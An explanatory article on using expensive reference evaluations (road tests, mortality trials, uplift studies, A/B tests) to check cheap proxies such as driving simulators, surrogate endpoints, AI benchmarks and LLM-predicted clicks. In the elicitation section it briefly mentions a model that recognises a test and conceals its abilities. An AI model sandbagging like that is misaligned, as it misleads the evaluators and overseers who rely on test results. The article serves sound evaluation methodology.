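# Using expensive evaluations to check the assumptions behind cheap ones

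## What are cheap and expensive evaluations, and what does a cheap one assume?

An evaluation is a procedure for judging how well a person, a product or a computer system does something. The most direct procedure is often too slow, costly or dangerous to run every time, so evaluators use a substitute. Medical researchers measure a laboratory marker, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of survival. Engineers try a vehicle in simulation before putting it on the road. AI developers score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a prescribed scoring method, before anyone uses the model for work. Each substitute relies on assumptions about how its result relates to what people care about. Evaluators can often test those assumptions by running a slower, more realistic evaluation on some of the same cases, but not by repeating the substitute.

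### A simulator and a road test

Piersma, Fuermaier and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Fitness to Drive in Patients with Alzheimer's Dementia*, tested whether a clinic could tell which patients are still fit to drive. Their 81 patients were to spend about half an hour in a driving simulator, where they followed a winding country road, gave way at intersections and merged onto a crowded motorway. On another day, each patient drove their own car for about 45 minutes with an examiner from the Dutch driving test organisation, who rated 60 aspects of the driving without knowing the diagnosis or the simulator results. Thirty-five patients passed. Using four simulator measures, including the number of collisions and how hard the car behind had to brake after a merge, the researchers correctly classified 75% of the 56 patients with usable simulator data as fit or unfit. Half of those 56 had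 passed the road test, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The 75% is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted their formula to the same patients they classified with it.

The *target outcome* is what the evaluator ultimately wants to know, in this case whether the patient will drive safely. The simulator ride is a *proxy evaluation*, a cheap, fast, repeatable test whose result stands in for the target outcome. The road test is the *reference evaluation*, a costlier test that is closer to the target outcome and that the researchers used to judge the proxy. Patients who took both tests supplied *paired results*. A reference evaluation need not be perfect. This road test lasted forty-five minutes, in daylight and with an examiner in the car, so it differed from a year of ordinary driving. *Cognitive impairment and driving*, a literature review, describes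 road tests as the usual gold standard but also as costly, open to subjective scoring and dependent on traffic conditions.

Paired results show two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a case that the proxy accepts and the reference evaluation rejects, and a *false fail* is the reverse. Piersma and colleagues combined the simulator with interviews and cognitive tests for the 55 patients who had completed everything. One cut-off gave one false pass and three false fails, while a stricter one gave no false passes and five false fails. Which cut-off is better depends on how the harm of an unsafe driver compares with the harm of taking away a safe driver's licence.

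*Fidelity* and *validity* are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely the conditions of a test match those in which the target outcome arises, and validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result. A simulator has more fidelity to driving than desk tests do, yet in the same 55 patients a set of desk tests did better than the simulator. The set consisted of a short cognitive screen, a reaction-time task, a quiz on traffic rules, and photographs of traffic for which patients had to say whether they would brake. The probability that a randomly chosen unfit driver would score worse than a randomly chosen fit one was about 95% for the desk tests and 86% for the simulator. With so few patients, some of that gap may be due to chance, but the *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covered 44 comparisons of simulated and real driving and also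 found no straightforward relation between a simulator's fidelity and its validity.

A test can also be valid for one conclusion and useless for another. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short cognitive screen scored out of 30, far cheaper than any simulator. *The MMSE should not be the sole indicator of fitness to drive* compared its scores with the road-test results of the same 81 patients. Everyone who scored 19 or less failed the road test, but so did a third of those who scored 25 or more. In this group, a low score was therefore good evidence that a patient was unfit to drive, but a high score was poor evidence of fitness.

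### Why there is no single ladder from cheap to expensive

An evaluation can be expensive in ways other than money. The Dutch road test took only slightly longer than the simulator rides, but it needed a specially trained examiner and exposed other road users to drivers who might be unsafe. Expert time is often scarce. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites a shared test of search engines that employed six contractors for two to four weeks and typically yielded judgements on a few tens of queries. In medicine, the obstacle can be ethical. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) gives the example of researchers who put anaesthetists through a simulated crisis after a night shift, because it would be wrong to let exhausted doctors treat patients just to measure the harm. Proxies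 can have drawbacks too. The driving simulator made 23 of the 81 patients dizzy or nauseous, along with 24 of the 45 healthy older people whom Piersma and colleagues tested for comparison.

Fidelity can't be measured on a single scale either. *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, on medical training, distinguishes physical fidelity (whether the equipment looks and works like the real thing), emotional fidelity (whether the scene provokes the feelings a real one would) and contextual fidelity (whether events unfold as they would in a clinic). An actor playing a distraught father during the resuscitation of a newborn adds a great deal of emotional fidelity but no physical fidelity. A training model can also be physically realistic in one respect and not in another. Lamé and Dixon-Woods report that, for practising ultrasound-guided access to a blood vessel, chicken breast reproduces the behaviour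 of ultrasound better than an elaborate manikin does, though it looks nothing like a patient.

So an evaluation can be closer to the target outcome in one respect and further from it in another. The road test has real traffic, but an examiner cannot arrange for a parked car to pull out in front of the patient. The simulator included that event, so the cheaper test may be more informative about emergencies.

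### The assumptions between a score and a conclusion

Philosophers of measurement have a compact way to write down what a proxy needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of extra assumptions that would make the conclusion follow. The more ambitious $I$ is, the longer the list in $A$ becomes. For a conclusion about real use, the list usually has at least six entries: the cases represent real use, the scoring is right, the test conditions carry over, the system shows its full ability, the people who will use it behave as supposed, and the relation still holds for the next system.

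Unrepresentative cases can mislead a whole field. Links between web pages are extremely helpful in web search, but in the early years of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search engines, several teams tried using them and concluded that they were at best no help. Thomas and colleagues explain that the tasks and the criteria for a relevant page did not resemble what people did on the web. To check whether cases are representative, the reference evaluation is a random sample of real requests, scored with the same care. A cheaper and narrower check is to collect new cases by the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. This result supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether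 the original procedure resembled anyone's actual use.

Scoring rules can be flawed even when the test cases are sound. The ImageNet contest gave each photograph one official label and allowed a model five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks on a picture labelled miniature schnauzer, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as an error, even if the picture shows a dog on a street. To test the scoring, a better-qualified judge has to rescore the same outputs. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for judgements by a topic expert who also had the original need behind the query. Disagreement between two less qualified judges shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Evaluators can also deliberately damage an answer, by adding factual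 errors or removing its sources, and check whether the score falls.

The next assumption concerns the conditions of the test. Driving-simulator researchers distinguish two standards, which *Beyond Basics* explains using alcohol. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers show statistically the same speeds and lane positions in it as on the road. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but alcohol changes them in a similar way in both places. The reference evaluation has the same drivers do the same task in the simulator and on the road. With AI products, the change in conditions is often larger than it sounds. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses companies that advertised legal-research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieve text from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then ran real queries through two vendors' tools and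 found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of the queries.

A test may also fail to bring out what the system can do. Piersma and colleagues had participants drive the same simulated intersections twice, in case they had trouble at first recognising signs and junctions on the screens. The healthy drivers averaged 0.82 collisions on the first pass and 0.36 on the second, though some of the improvement may come from remembering where the parked car pulls out. An examiner who saw only the first pass would have considerably underestimated their driving ability. For AI models, *elicitation* means the prompting, tools and training used to bring out full ability in a test. It matters a lot for agents, AI systems that take many steps and use tools to finish a task. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, note that an agent benchmark measures a model together with its scaffold,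 the software that directs its search and tool use, so part of the score is due to the scaffold. A suitable reference evaluation gives a skilled team much more time, better tools and perhaps the chance to train the model further, and records how much the score changes. This is harder if the model recognises the test and conceals what it can do.

Testing an AI system alone cannot check assumptions about what users do with its output. Reynolds gives an example with invented figures. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Both results could be sound and a fifth of the final memos could still be defective, because the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and nobody has told the lawyers to look for missing cases. A reference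 evaluation here has to include the users, with someone scoring the same work before and after they review it. The most developed form is an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without access to an AI system.

Finally, a relation between cheap and expensive results found in one group may not hold in another. *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* reviewed three comparisons of simulated and on-road driving. Simulator results tracked road test results in both studies of people with Alzheimer's disease, but did not predict them in the one study of people with other dementias. Only paired results from the new group, which for AI is usually the next model, can show whether the relation still holds.

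Checking each assumption separately still isn't enough, which is Reynolds's main point. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft has a defect, and $Z$ whether the memo has a defect after a lawyer's review. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B).$$

One study may estimate how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, $P(D \mid B)$. Another may estimate how often defects survive review on average, $P(Z \mid D)$. The formula uses $P(Z \mid D, B)$, the survival rate for systems with that particular score. The average can safely replace it only if, among defective drafts, the score doesn't help predict whether the defect survives review.

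Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos, and one scores higher than the other on a benchmark. The low scorer produces 180 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations that are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 176. The high scorer produces 20, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 4. Reviewers have caught 180 of the 200 defective drafts, or 90%, so anyone who applies that average to the high scorer will expect 2 of its defective memos to get through. In fact 16 do, compared with 4 from the low scorer. The benchmark and the study of reviewers could both be flawless, and an evaluator would find the error only by following each system's drafts through review.

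### Four tiers of evidence on biological risk

Evaluators who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon face an extreme version of the problem, because nobody is willing to observe the target outcome. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by SecureBio, which works on such tests, sorts the available evidence into four tiers.

The lowest tier is theoretical argument, which draws on the history of failed weapons programmes, interviews with experts, forecasting exercises and analogies from AI's usefulness in coding. It is nearly free and it got the field started, but it won't persuade a sceptic. The second tier is automated evaluations, which range from multiple-choice biology exams to tasks in which agents redesign a pathogen's genome on a computer. SecureBio estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that each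 later run costs a fraction of that. The third tier is the real-world uplift study, in which people attempt laboratory work with or without AI. A large one costs millions, and researchers might manage to repeat it once a year, but new models appear more often than that. The fourth tier is actual incidents and near-misses. Even these might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI.

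The tiers are a useful ordering by cost and persuasiveness, but they don't all measure the same quantity with increasing precision. NTI (2026), in an overview of a working group on biological evaluations, points out that such evaluations can support conclusions about a model's capability, how well safeguards work or human uplift, depending on their design, but that none of them measures biological risk directly. Expensive evaluations can also miss a risk. SecureBio warns that if a study has too few participants or the wrong kind of task, people may read it as showing "no risk" when its design couldn't detect the risk. Cheap evaluations, like the cognitive screen for drivers, provide stronger evidence when the result is poor than when it is good. If a model does badly after serious elicitation, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability. If it does well, the link between that result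 and a novice succeeding in a laboratory remains poorly understood.

SecureBio proposes using the third tier to interpret the second. If an uplift study records in detail how participants used a model and where they failed, researchers can look for benchmark tasks on which models fail in the same way, then run those tasks on every new model. SecureBio calls these tasks "correlates of uplift". Finding them would take a lot of guesswork about what a participant would have done with a better answer.

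### Testing, correcting and replacing

SecureBio's plan depends on using a reference evaluation to test an assumption behind the proxy. This test requires proxy scores that vary. If a law firm wants to know whether benchmark scores predict defects in its own memos, it has to give the same requests to several systems with different benchmark scores. Reynolds observes that with only one system, the benchmark score is the same for every request, so it can't explain why some memos fail.

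An expensive evaluation can also correct a proxy's estimate without replacing the proxy. Suppose a simulator passes 800 of 1,000 drivers, and five of 50 drivers drawn at random from those 800 then fail a road test. The clinic can estimate that about 720 of the 800 are fit to drive. To estimate how many of the other 200 the simulator wrongly failed, it must road-test some of them too. There are statistical methods for doing this efficiently and for stating the remaining uncertainty.

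The last use of an expensive evaluation is to replace the proxy. A firm can sample its own requests, run them through the product and review procedure it intends to adopt, and count the defects in the finished memos. If the count is low enough, it can go ahead regardless of the benchmark score. Reynolds thinks this is often the better course because it requires fewer steps of inference. But the result applies only to that product, that procedure and those kinds of request. It provides no evidence for or against the benchmark, so when the vendor changes the model, the firm has no tested proxy and may have to run the study again.

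## Why can a measure that tracks an outcome still mislead?

A clinic can use any test score that correlates with safe driving to predict which patients will drive safely, whatever the reason for the correlation. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it improves a laboratory marker also assumes that changing the marker will change the patient's outcome. Many markers that predict outcomes well are unreliable for judging treatments. In the best-known case, two heart drugs improved the marker in the patients selected for a trial but more than doubled their death rate.

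### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some heart attack survivors develop frequent premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Fleming and Powers report in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012) that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received the drugs after a heart attack.

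The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They tried these patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the beats subsided. A drug suppressed them in 1,727 patients, or 75%. Only these patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to active drug or placebo. This selection favoured the drugs, and it meant that nobody could blame a bad result on patients whose beats hadn't responded. The investigators seem to have expected the drugs to help. As DeMets explains in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, their rules for monitoring the trial set a statistical boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for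 harm.

In 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the final count after an average of ten months was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively.

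Fainting, heart failure and second heart attacks that patients survived were about equally common in both groups, so these less severe events gave no warning. A doctor with a few dozen such patients would have seen their premature beats disappear but would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. The investigators found them by comparing deaths in the drug and placebo groups, but even then they could not explain how the drugs were killing people.

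Premature heartbeats do predict sudden death. The mistake was to infer that a drug that removes them also removes the risk.

### Four causal routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, describe four ways this inference can fail, each a different departure from the ideal case. In the ideal case, the disease changes the marker, the marker changes the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the marker.

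Sometimes a marker tracks an outcome only because both depend on something else. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies. Fleming and Powers explain that the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the cell count and the risk to the baby. A drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

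In other cases the marker is on only one of several causal paths to the outcome, and the treatment has too little effect on the others. A Swedish trial compared two vaccines against whooping cough. The vaccine that produced stronger responses on two leading antibody markers prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that the more effective vaccine contained additional components, which provoked immune responses that the two markers didn't measure.

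A treatment can also work through a path that the marker doesn't measure, in which case a test based on the marker will reject a useful treatment. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells are bad at killing bacteria. Researchers planning a trial of interferon gamma seriously considered measuring bacterial killing instead of infections, which would have made the trial smaller and shorter. They decided to count infections, and the drug reduced them by 70%. It had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the shorter trial would have led them to reject a drug that worked.

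Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. Fleming and Powers think this probably happened with encainide and flecainide. They give the same explanation for torcetrapib, a drug that substantially raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and lowered LDL, the "bad" kind. Researchers ended its main trial early because more patients were dying on it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may have caused the extra deaths.

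A marker can be part of how a treatment affects an outcome and still mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Reteplase and alteplase both dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. An hour after treatment, 51% of patients on reteplase had good blood flow in the blocked artery, compared with 37% on alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was 7.43% on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then re-examined the earlier data and found that at 30 minutes, more patients had good flow on alteplase (39%) than on reteplase (27%). Nobody had known how much early flow matters compared with later flow.

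A large improvement in a marker doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. Fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

Specialists collected these failures because they were instructive, so they don't show how often surrogates mislead. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials whose main result was a surrogate endpoint overestimated the benefit of treatment by more than 40% on average, although the true figure could be as low as 5%. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main result, depending on the field and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*).

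### How a marker can predict survival in both groups and still be wrong about the drug

Researchers can't reliably catch such failures just by checking whether the marker still predicts the outcome among patients who take the drug. An imaginary trial shows why. Unlike CAST, it enrols patients whether or not a drug can suppress their premature beats.

Suppose that without the drug, 2% of patients whose beats subside die within a year, compared with 6% of those whose beats don't. On placebo, the beats subside in 20% of patients, so the death rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%. The drug suppresses the beats in 80% of patients, so anyone who relies on the marker will predict a death rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%, a little over half the rate on placebo.

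Now suppose the drug also has a toxic effect that adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it. Patients on the drug whose beats subside have a 7% risk, and the rest have an 11% risk. The true death rate on the drug is 7.8%.

| Group of 1,000 patients | Deaths with suppression | Deaths without suppression | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 52 |
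| Drug, as the marker predicts | 16 of 800 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 |
| Drug, with the toxic effect | 56 of 800 (7%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 78 |

In both real groups, patients with suppressed beats are 4 percentage points less likely to die than those without. In the two groups combined, 6.0% of patients with suppression die, compared with 7.0% of those without. Every check therefore links the marker to survival, yet the drug kills 26 more people per thousand than placebo does. Its toxic effect is 5 points, but anything above 2.4 points would have outweighed the drug's benefit.

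Something similar happened in the Normal Hematocrit Trial, which Fleming and Powers describe. Hematocrit is the share of blood volume that consists of red cells, and it is low in people with kidney failure. The trial gave 1,233 of these patients either a standard or a high dose of epoetin, a drug that raises it. On both doses, patients who reached a higher hematocrit were less likely to die, and in the two groups combined, each 10-point increase went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely.

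### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what would have to be true for a surrogate to be safe from this problem. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, list his four criteria. The treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, and the surrogate captures the full effect of the treatment on the outcome. The last criterion does most of the work. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, it requires

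$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The condition is that once you know a patient's marker, also knowing their treatment does not change your estimate of their chance of dying. The invented drug violates this condition because a patient with suppressed beats has a 2% risk of dying on placebo and a 7% risk on the drug. Reynolds's law-firm example in the previous section has the same structure, with the benchmark score in place of the treatment.

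If the Prentice criterion holds, a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome. But *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that, contrary to popular belief, an effect on the surrogate doesn't imply an effect on the outcome, even when the criterion holds. Suppose high and low values of a marker are equally dangerous and only middle values are safe. A drug that moves patients from high to low has a large effect on the marker and none on survival, even though risk depends only on the marker.

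The condition is also very hard to verify. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the usual test, in which researchers predict the true outcome from the treatment with a regression, then add the surrogate and see whether the apparent effect of the treatment disappears. But failing to detect a remaining effect doesn't prove that there is none. In the invented trial, researchers would have to rule out a direct harm of 2.4 points. That would take at least roughly as many patients as a trial that counted deaths, so they'd save nothing.

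A second difficulty is that patients with the same marker value in the two groups may not be alike. In the invented example, the beats subside in only a fifth of patients on placebo, and these patients could have unusually healthy hearts. On the drug, the beats subside in most patients, healthy or not. Randomisation makes the two whole groups comparable, but not these subgroups. Statisticians have methods for separating a treatment's direct effect from its effect through the marker, but Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that these methods need assumptions nobody can test.

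Researchers could instead use biology to argue that the condition holds. Fleming and Powers say this requires knowing the main pathways by which the disease harms patients, how much of the treatment's intended effect on those pathways the marker captures, and every unintended effect that matters to patients. Such knowledge is rare, and the CAST investigators didn't have it even after the trial. Fleming and Powers conclude that the most reliable evidence comes from collecting many randomised trials that measured both the marker and the true outcome.

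### Comparing patients and comparing trials

A collection of trials allows researchers to ask two separate questions. *Individual-level association* is whether patients with a better marker do better. Any group of patients can answer that. *Trial-level association* is whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. To answer it, researchers treat each randomised trial as a single data point with two numbers: the effect of the treatment on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the target outcome, $\beta_i$. They then fit a line through the points:

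$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + e_i.$$

The slope $b$ is the extra benefit in the target outcome associated with each extra unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept $a$ is the expected effect of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged, so it should be close to zero. The error $e_i$ is how far trial $i$ lies from the line. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in effects on the target outcome that the line explains. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it.

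One surrogate used in breast cancer trials predicts individual patients' outcomes well but treatment effects poorly. Many patients receive drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had relapses and other serious events at 44% of the rate of patients without one, which is a very strong individual-level association. But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about how much a new drug delayed relapse from how much it increased complete responses.

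Buyse and colleagues offer several explanations. A treatment may have direct effects on survival that the response doesn't reflect. Patients with less dangerous cancers may both respond better and live longer, whatever drug they get. They think the most important explanation is that doctors may prescribe more aggressive treatment after surgery when a patient doesn't have a complete response. If that treatment works, more patients given the worse of two initial drugs will receive it, and as a group they can survive as long as patients given the better drug. The relation across trials between a drug's effect on response and its effect on survival then disappears, even if complete response does prolong life.

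Critics objected that the analysis included only 12 trials, which tested very different treatments on mixed types of tumour. These limitations make it uncertain how weak the relation is, but they don't make the individual-level result evidence about drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response for accelerated approval, which is provisional, but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval.

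Kidney disease has one of the best-validated surrogates. Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to progress to dialysis or a transplant, so a trial of early treatment can't wait for that outcome. Researchers instead measure how quickly the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, declines. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reviews an analysis of 66 randomised trials. The effect of treatment on GFR decline over three years predicted its effect on kidney failure with an $R^2$ of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00).

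The fitted line, which gives the effect on kidney failure as the logarithm of a hazard ratio, had a slope of −0.35 and an intercept of −0.04. If one treatment slows the yearly decline in GFR by 0.75 units more than another, the line predicts a hazard of kidney failure about 23% lower, since $e^{-0.35 \times 0.75} \approx 0.77$. The intercept was close to zero, so treatments that did nothing for GFR did little for kidney failure either, which is the evidence against hidden direct effects that was missing for the heart drugs.

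Some of this agreement comes from how the trials defined kidney failure. The definition included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to estimate GFR, as well as dialysis and transplants. The surrogate and the target outcome are therefore partly the same measurement taken at different times. This overlap makes biological sense, because patients can't reach kidney failure without a fall in GFR, but the 0.97 is not evidence that GFR decline would predict how long patients live or how well they feel.

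Surrogates often predict some outcomes much better than others. Blood pressure is an accepted surrogate in trials of hypertension drugs because of randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on stroke very well, on heart attacks and death less well, and on heart failure poorly. Researchers also had to check each class of drug separately, since different classes can have different side effects.

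### How big an improvement in the surrogate is enough?

Researchers have not agreed on the value of $R^2$ at which a surrogate becomes acceptable. Taylor and colleagues cite a German standard that amounts to 0.72 or more. Belin and colleagues used 0.6 when they reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. In 47 of the studies, the researchers concluded that the surrogate was valid, but in 15 of those they reported no numbers that supported the conclusion.

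Even a high $R^2$ isn't enough to interpret a new trial, because it doesn't measure the slope or the size of the effect. Statisticians therefore use the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would lead them to predict a non-zero effect on the target outcome. To find it, they draw an uncertainty band around the fitted line and see where the whole band first lies on the side of benefit. A weaker relation makes the band wider, so a new treatment needs a larger effect on the surrogate before they can predict a benefit.

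*Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf et al., 2024) gives an example from follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. An analysis of 13 trials with 3,837 patients tested whether the share of patients in complete remission at 30 months could stand in for progression-free survival. The $R^2$ was 0.88. Even so, if 50% of patients on the standard treatment are in remission at 30 months, a new treatment needs to reach about 61% before researchers can predict a significant effect on progression-free survival.

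Progression-free survival is itself a stand-in for how long patients live, and that link is much weaker. Simon and colleagues list an analysis of 22 follicular lymphoma trials in which the $R^2$ between progression-free survival and overall survival was only 0.15. A treatment that clears the 11-point threshold will probably delay progression, but it may not help patients live longer. Delaying progression may still be worthwhile, particularly if the treatment is easy to tolerate.

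### Language-model predictions as surrogates for users

Websites and apps run randomised trials called A/B tests, in which some users see one version of a page and others see another. These tests take weeks and use up traffic, so some companies would like to ask a language model how a user would respond to each version and compare the answers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper by researchers at Spotify, uses surrogate theory to determine when comparing the model's answers would give the right result.

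The model doesn't have to predict users' behaviour accurately. If it always predicts twice as many clicks as there are, the company can learn the correction from past A/B tests and apply it. Let $W$ be the version, $X$ whatever is known about the user or the page in advance, $Y$ the user's actual response and $Y^*$ the model's prediction. From past tests with human users, the company estimates a calibration function

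$$\mu(x, y^*) = E[Y \mid X = x,\, Y^* = y^*],$$

which gives the average human response that goes with each prediction. It then estimates the effect of a new change from predictions alone, as the average of $\mu(X, Y^*)$ for the new version minus its average for the old one.

Two assumptions have to hold. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition again: once you know $X$ and $Y^*$, also knowing the version doesn't help you predict how users respond. The prediction therefore has to reflect everything about the two versions that makes a difference to users. Users never see the prediction, so it can't cause their clicks the way high blood pressure causes strokes. *Comparability* means that a given prediction corresponds to the same human response in the new experiment as in the old ones. In an ordinary A/B test, random assignment makes both assumptions unnecessary.

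Another problem is that randomness in the model's answers makes the calibrated effect look smaller than it is when a company relies on one answer per case. Persson and colleagues show that averaging several answers reduces this bias.

The researchers tried the method on an archive of 32,487 headline tests that the website Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real users, the question headlines had a click rate 0.116 percentage points lower. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers. These raw predictions were also lower for the question headlines, but by only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real difference. A linear calibration raised the predicted difference to 0.056 points. Two more flexible methods, random forests and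 gradient-boosted trees, raised it to 0.079 and 0.072.

The best calibrated estimate is still about a third too small, so Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for a general audience, overstates the result when it describes this as recovering the effect. The researchers can say only that the remaining gap is within sampling error, which is large with 417 tests. The data are compatible with anything from no gap to one nearly as large as the effect itself.

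Persson and colleagues also devised a test that can refute surrogacy using past data. They fitted the calibration to the earliest 80% of the 417 tests and checked whether its average error on the remaining 20% was zero. The linear calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the flexible methods passed. But this test checks only whether the calibration gets the overall level of clicks right, so a method could pass and still be wrong about the difference between two versions, which is what a company wants to know. The test also can't be run on a kind of change that users have never seen, where skipping the A/B test would save the most. Spotify adds that headlines are close to an ideal case, since language models learn from vast amounts of text about what makes people click. A new page layout or a price change would be harder.

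### From one effect to many product changes

The headline study estimated only the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. A company that wants to approve changes without A/B tests needs to know whether its cheap evaluation predicts the effects of many different changes. This is called trial-level association, with each past change playing the role of a clinical trial. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that trial-level association and Prentice's condition can each hold without the other. Suppose that in each experiment, users' responses depend on the version only through the evaluation score, but a higher score means more clicks in half the experiments and fewer in the other half. Prentice's condition holds in every experiment, yet the company can't predict from an improved score whether clicks will go up or down.

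Schultzberg works out the consequences for an invented customer-support chatbot. The company scores each change to the chatbot on a set of test questions and wants to predict whether it will increase the share of real customers whose problems get resolved. The true $R^2$ across past changes is 0.6, but noise in both the evaluation and the A/B tests would reduce the measured $R^2$ to 0.24, so the company first has to correct for the noise. After that correction, each extra point on the evaluation predicts an extra 0.093 points in the resolution rate, and individual changes vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points.

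Suppose the company will accept at most a 10% chance that a change it approves does no good or does harm. Assuming a normal distribution, the predicted gain must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 ≈ 0.28 points, which requires the evaluation score to improve by at least 2.94 points. This minimum improvement is the surrogate threshold effect, used here as an approval rule. Only 14% of changes would meet it, and another 6% would score badly enough for the company to drop them. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though some reviewers of cancer trials would accept an $R^2$ of 0.6.

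If a language model does the scoring, a change to the chatbot can also affect the scorer directly, much as the hypothetical heart drug affected survival directly. In an example from Schultzberg, a change raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the scorer recognises only 87% of good answers in the new style, compared with 90% normally. The measured share therefore falls by 0.25 points, and adding test questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

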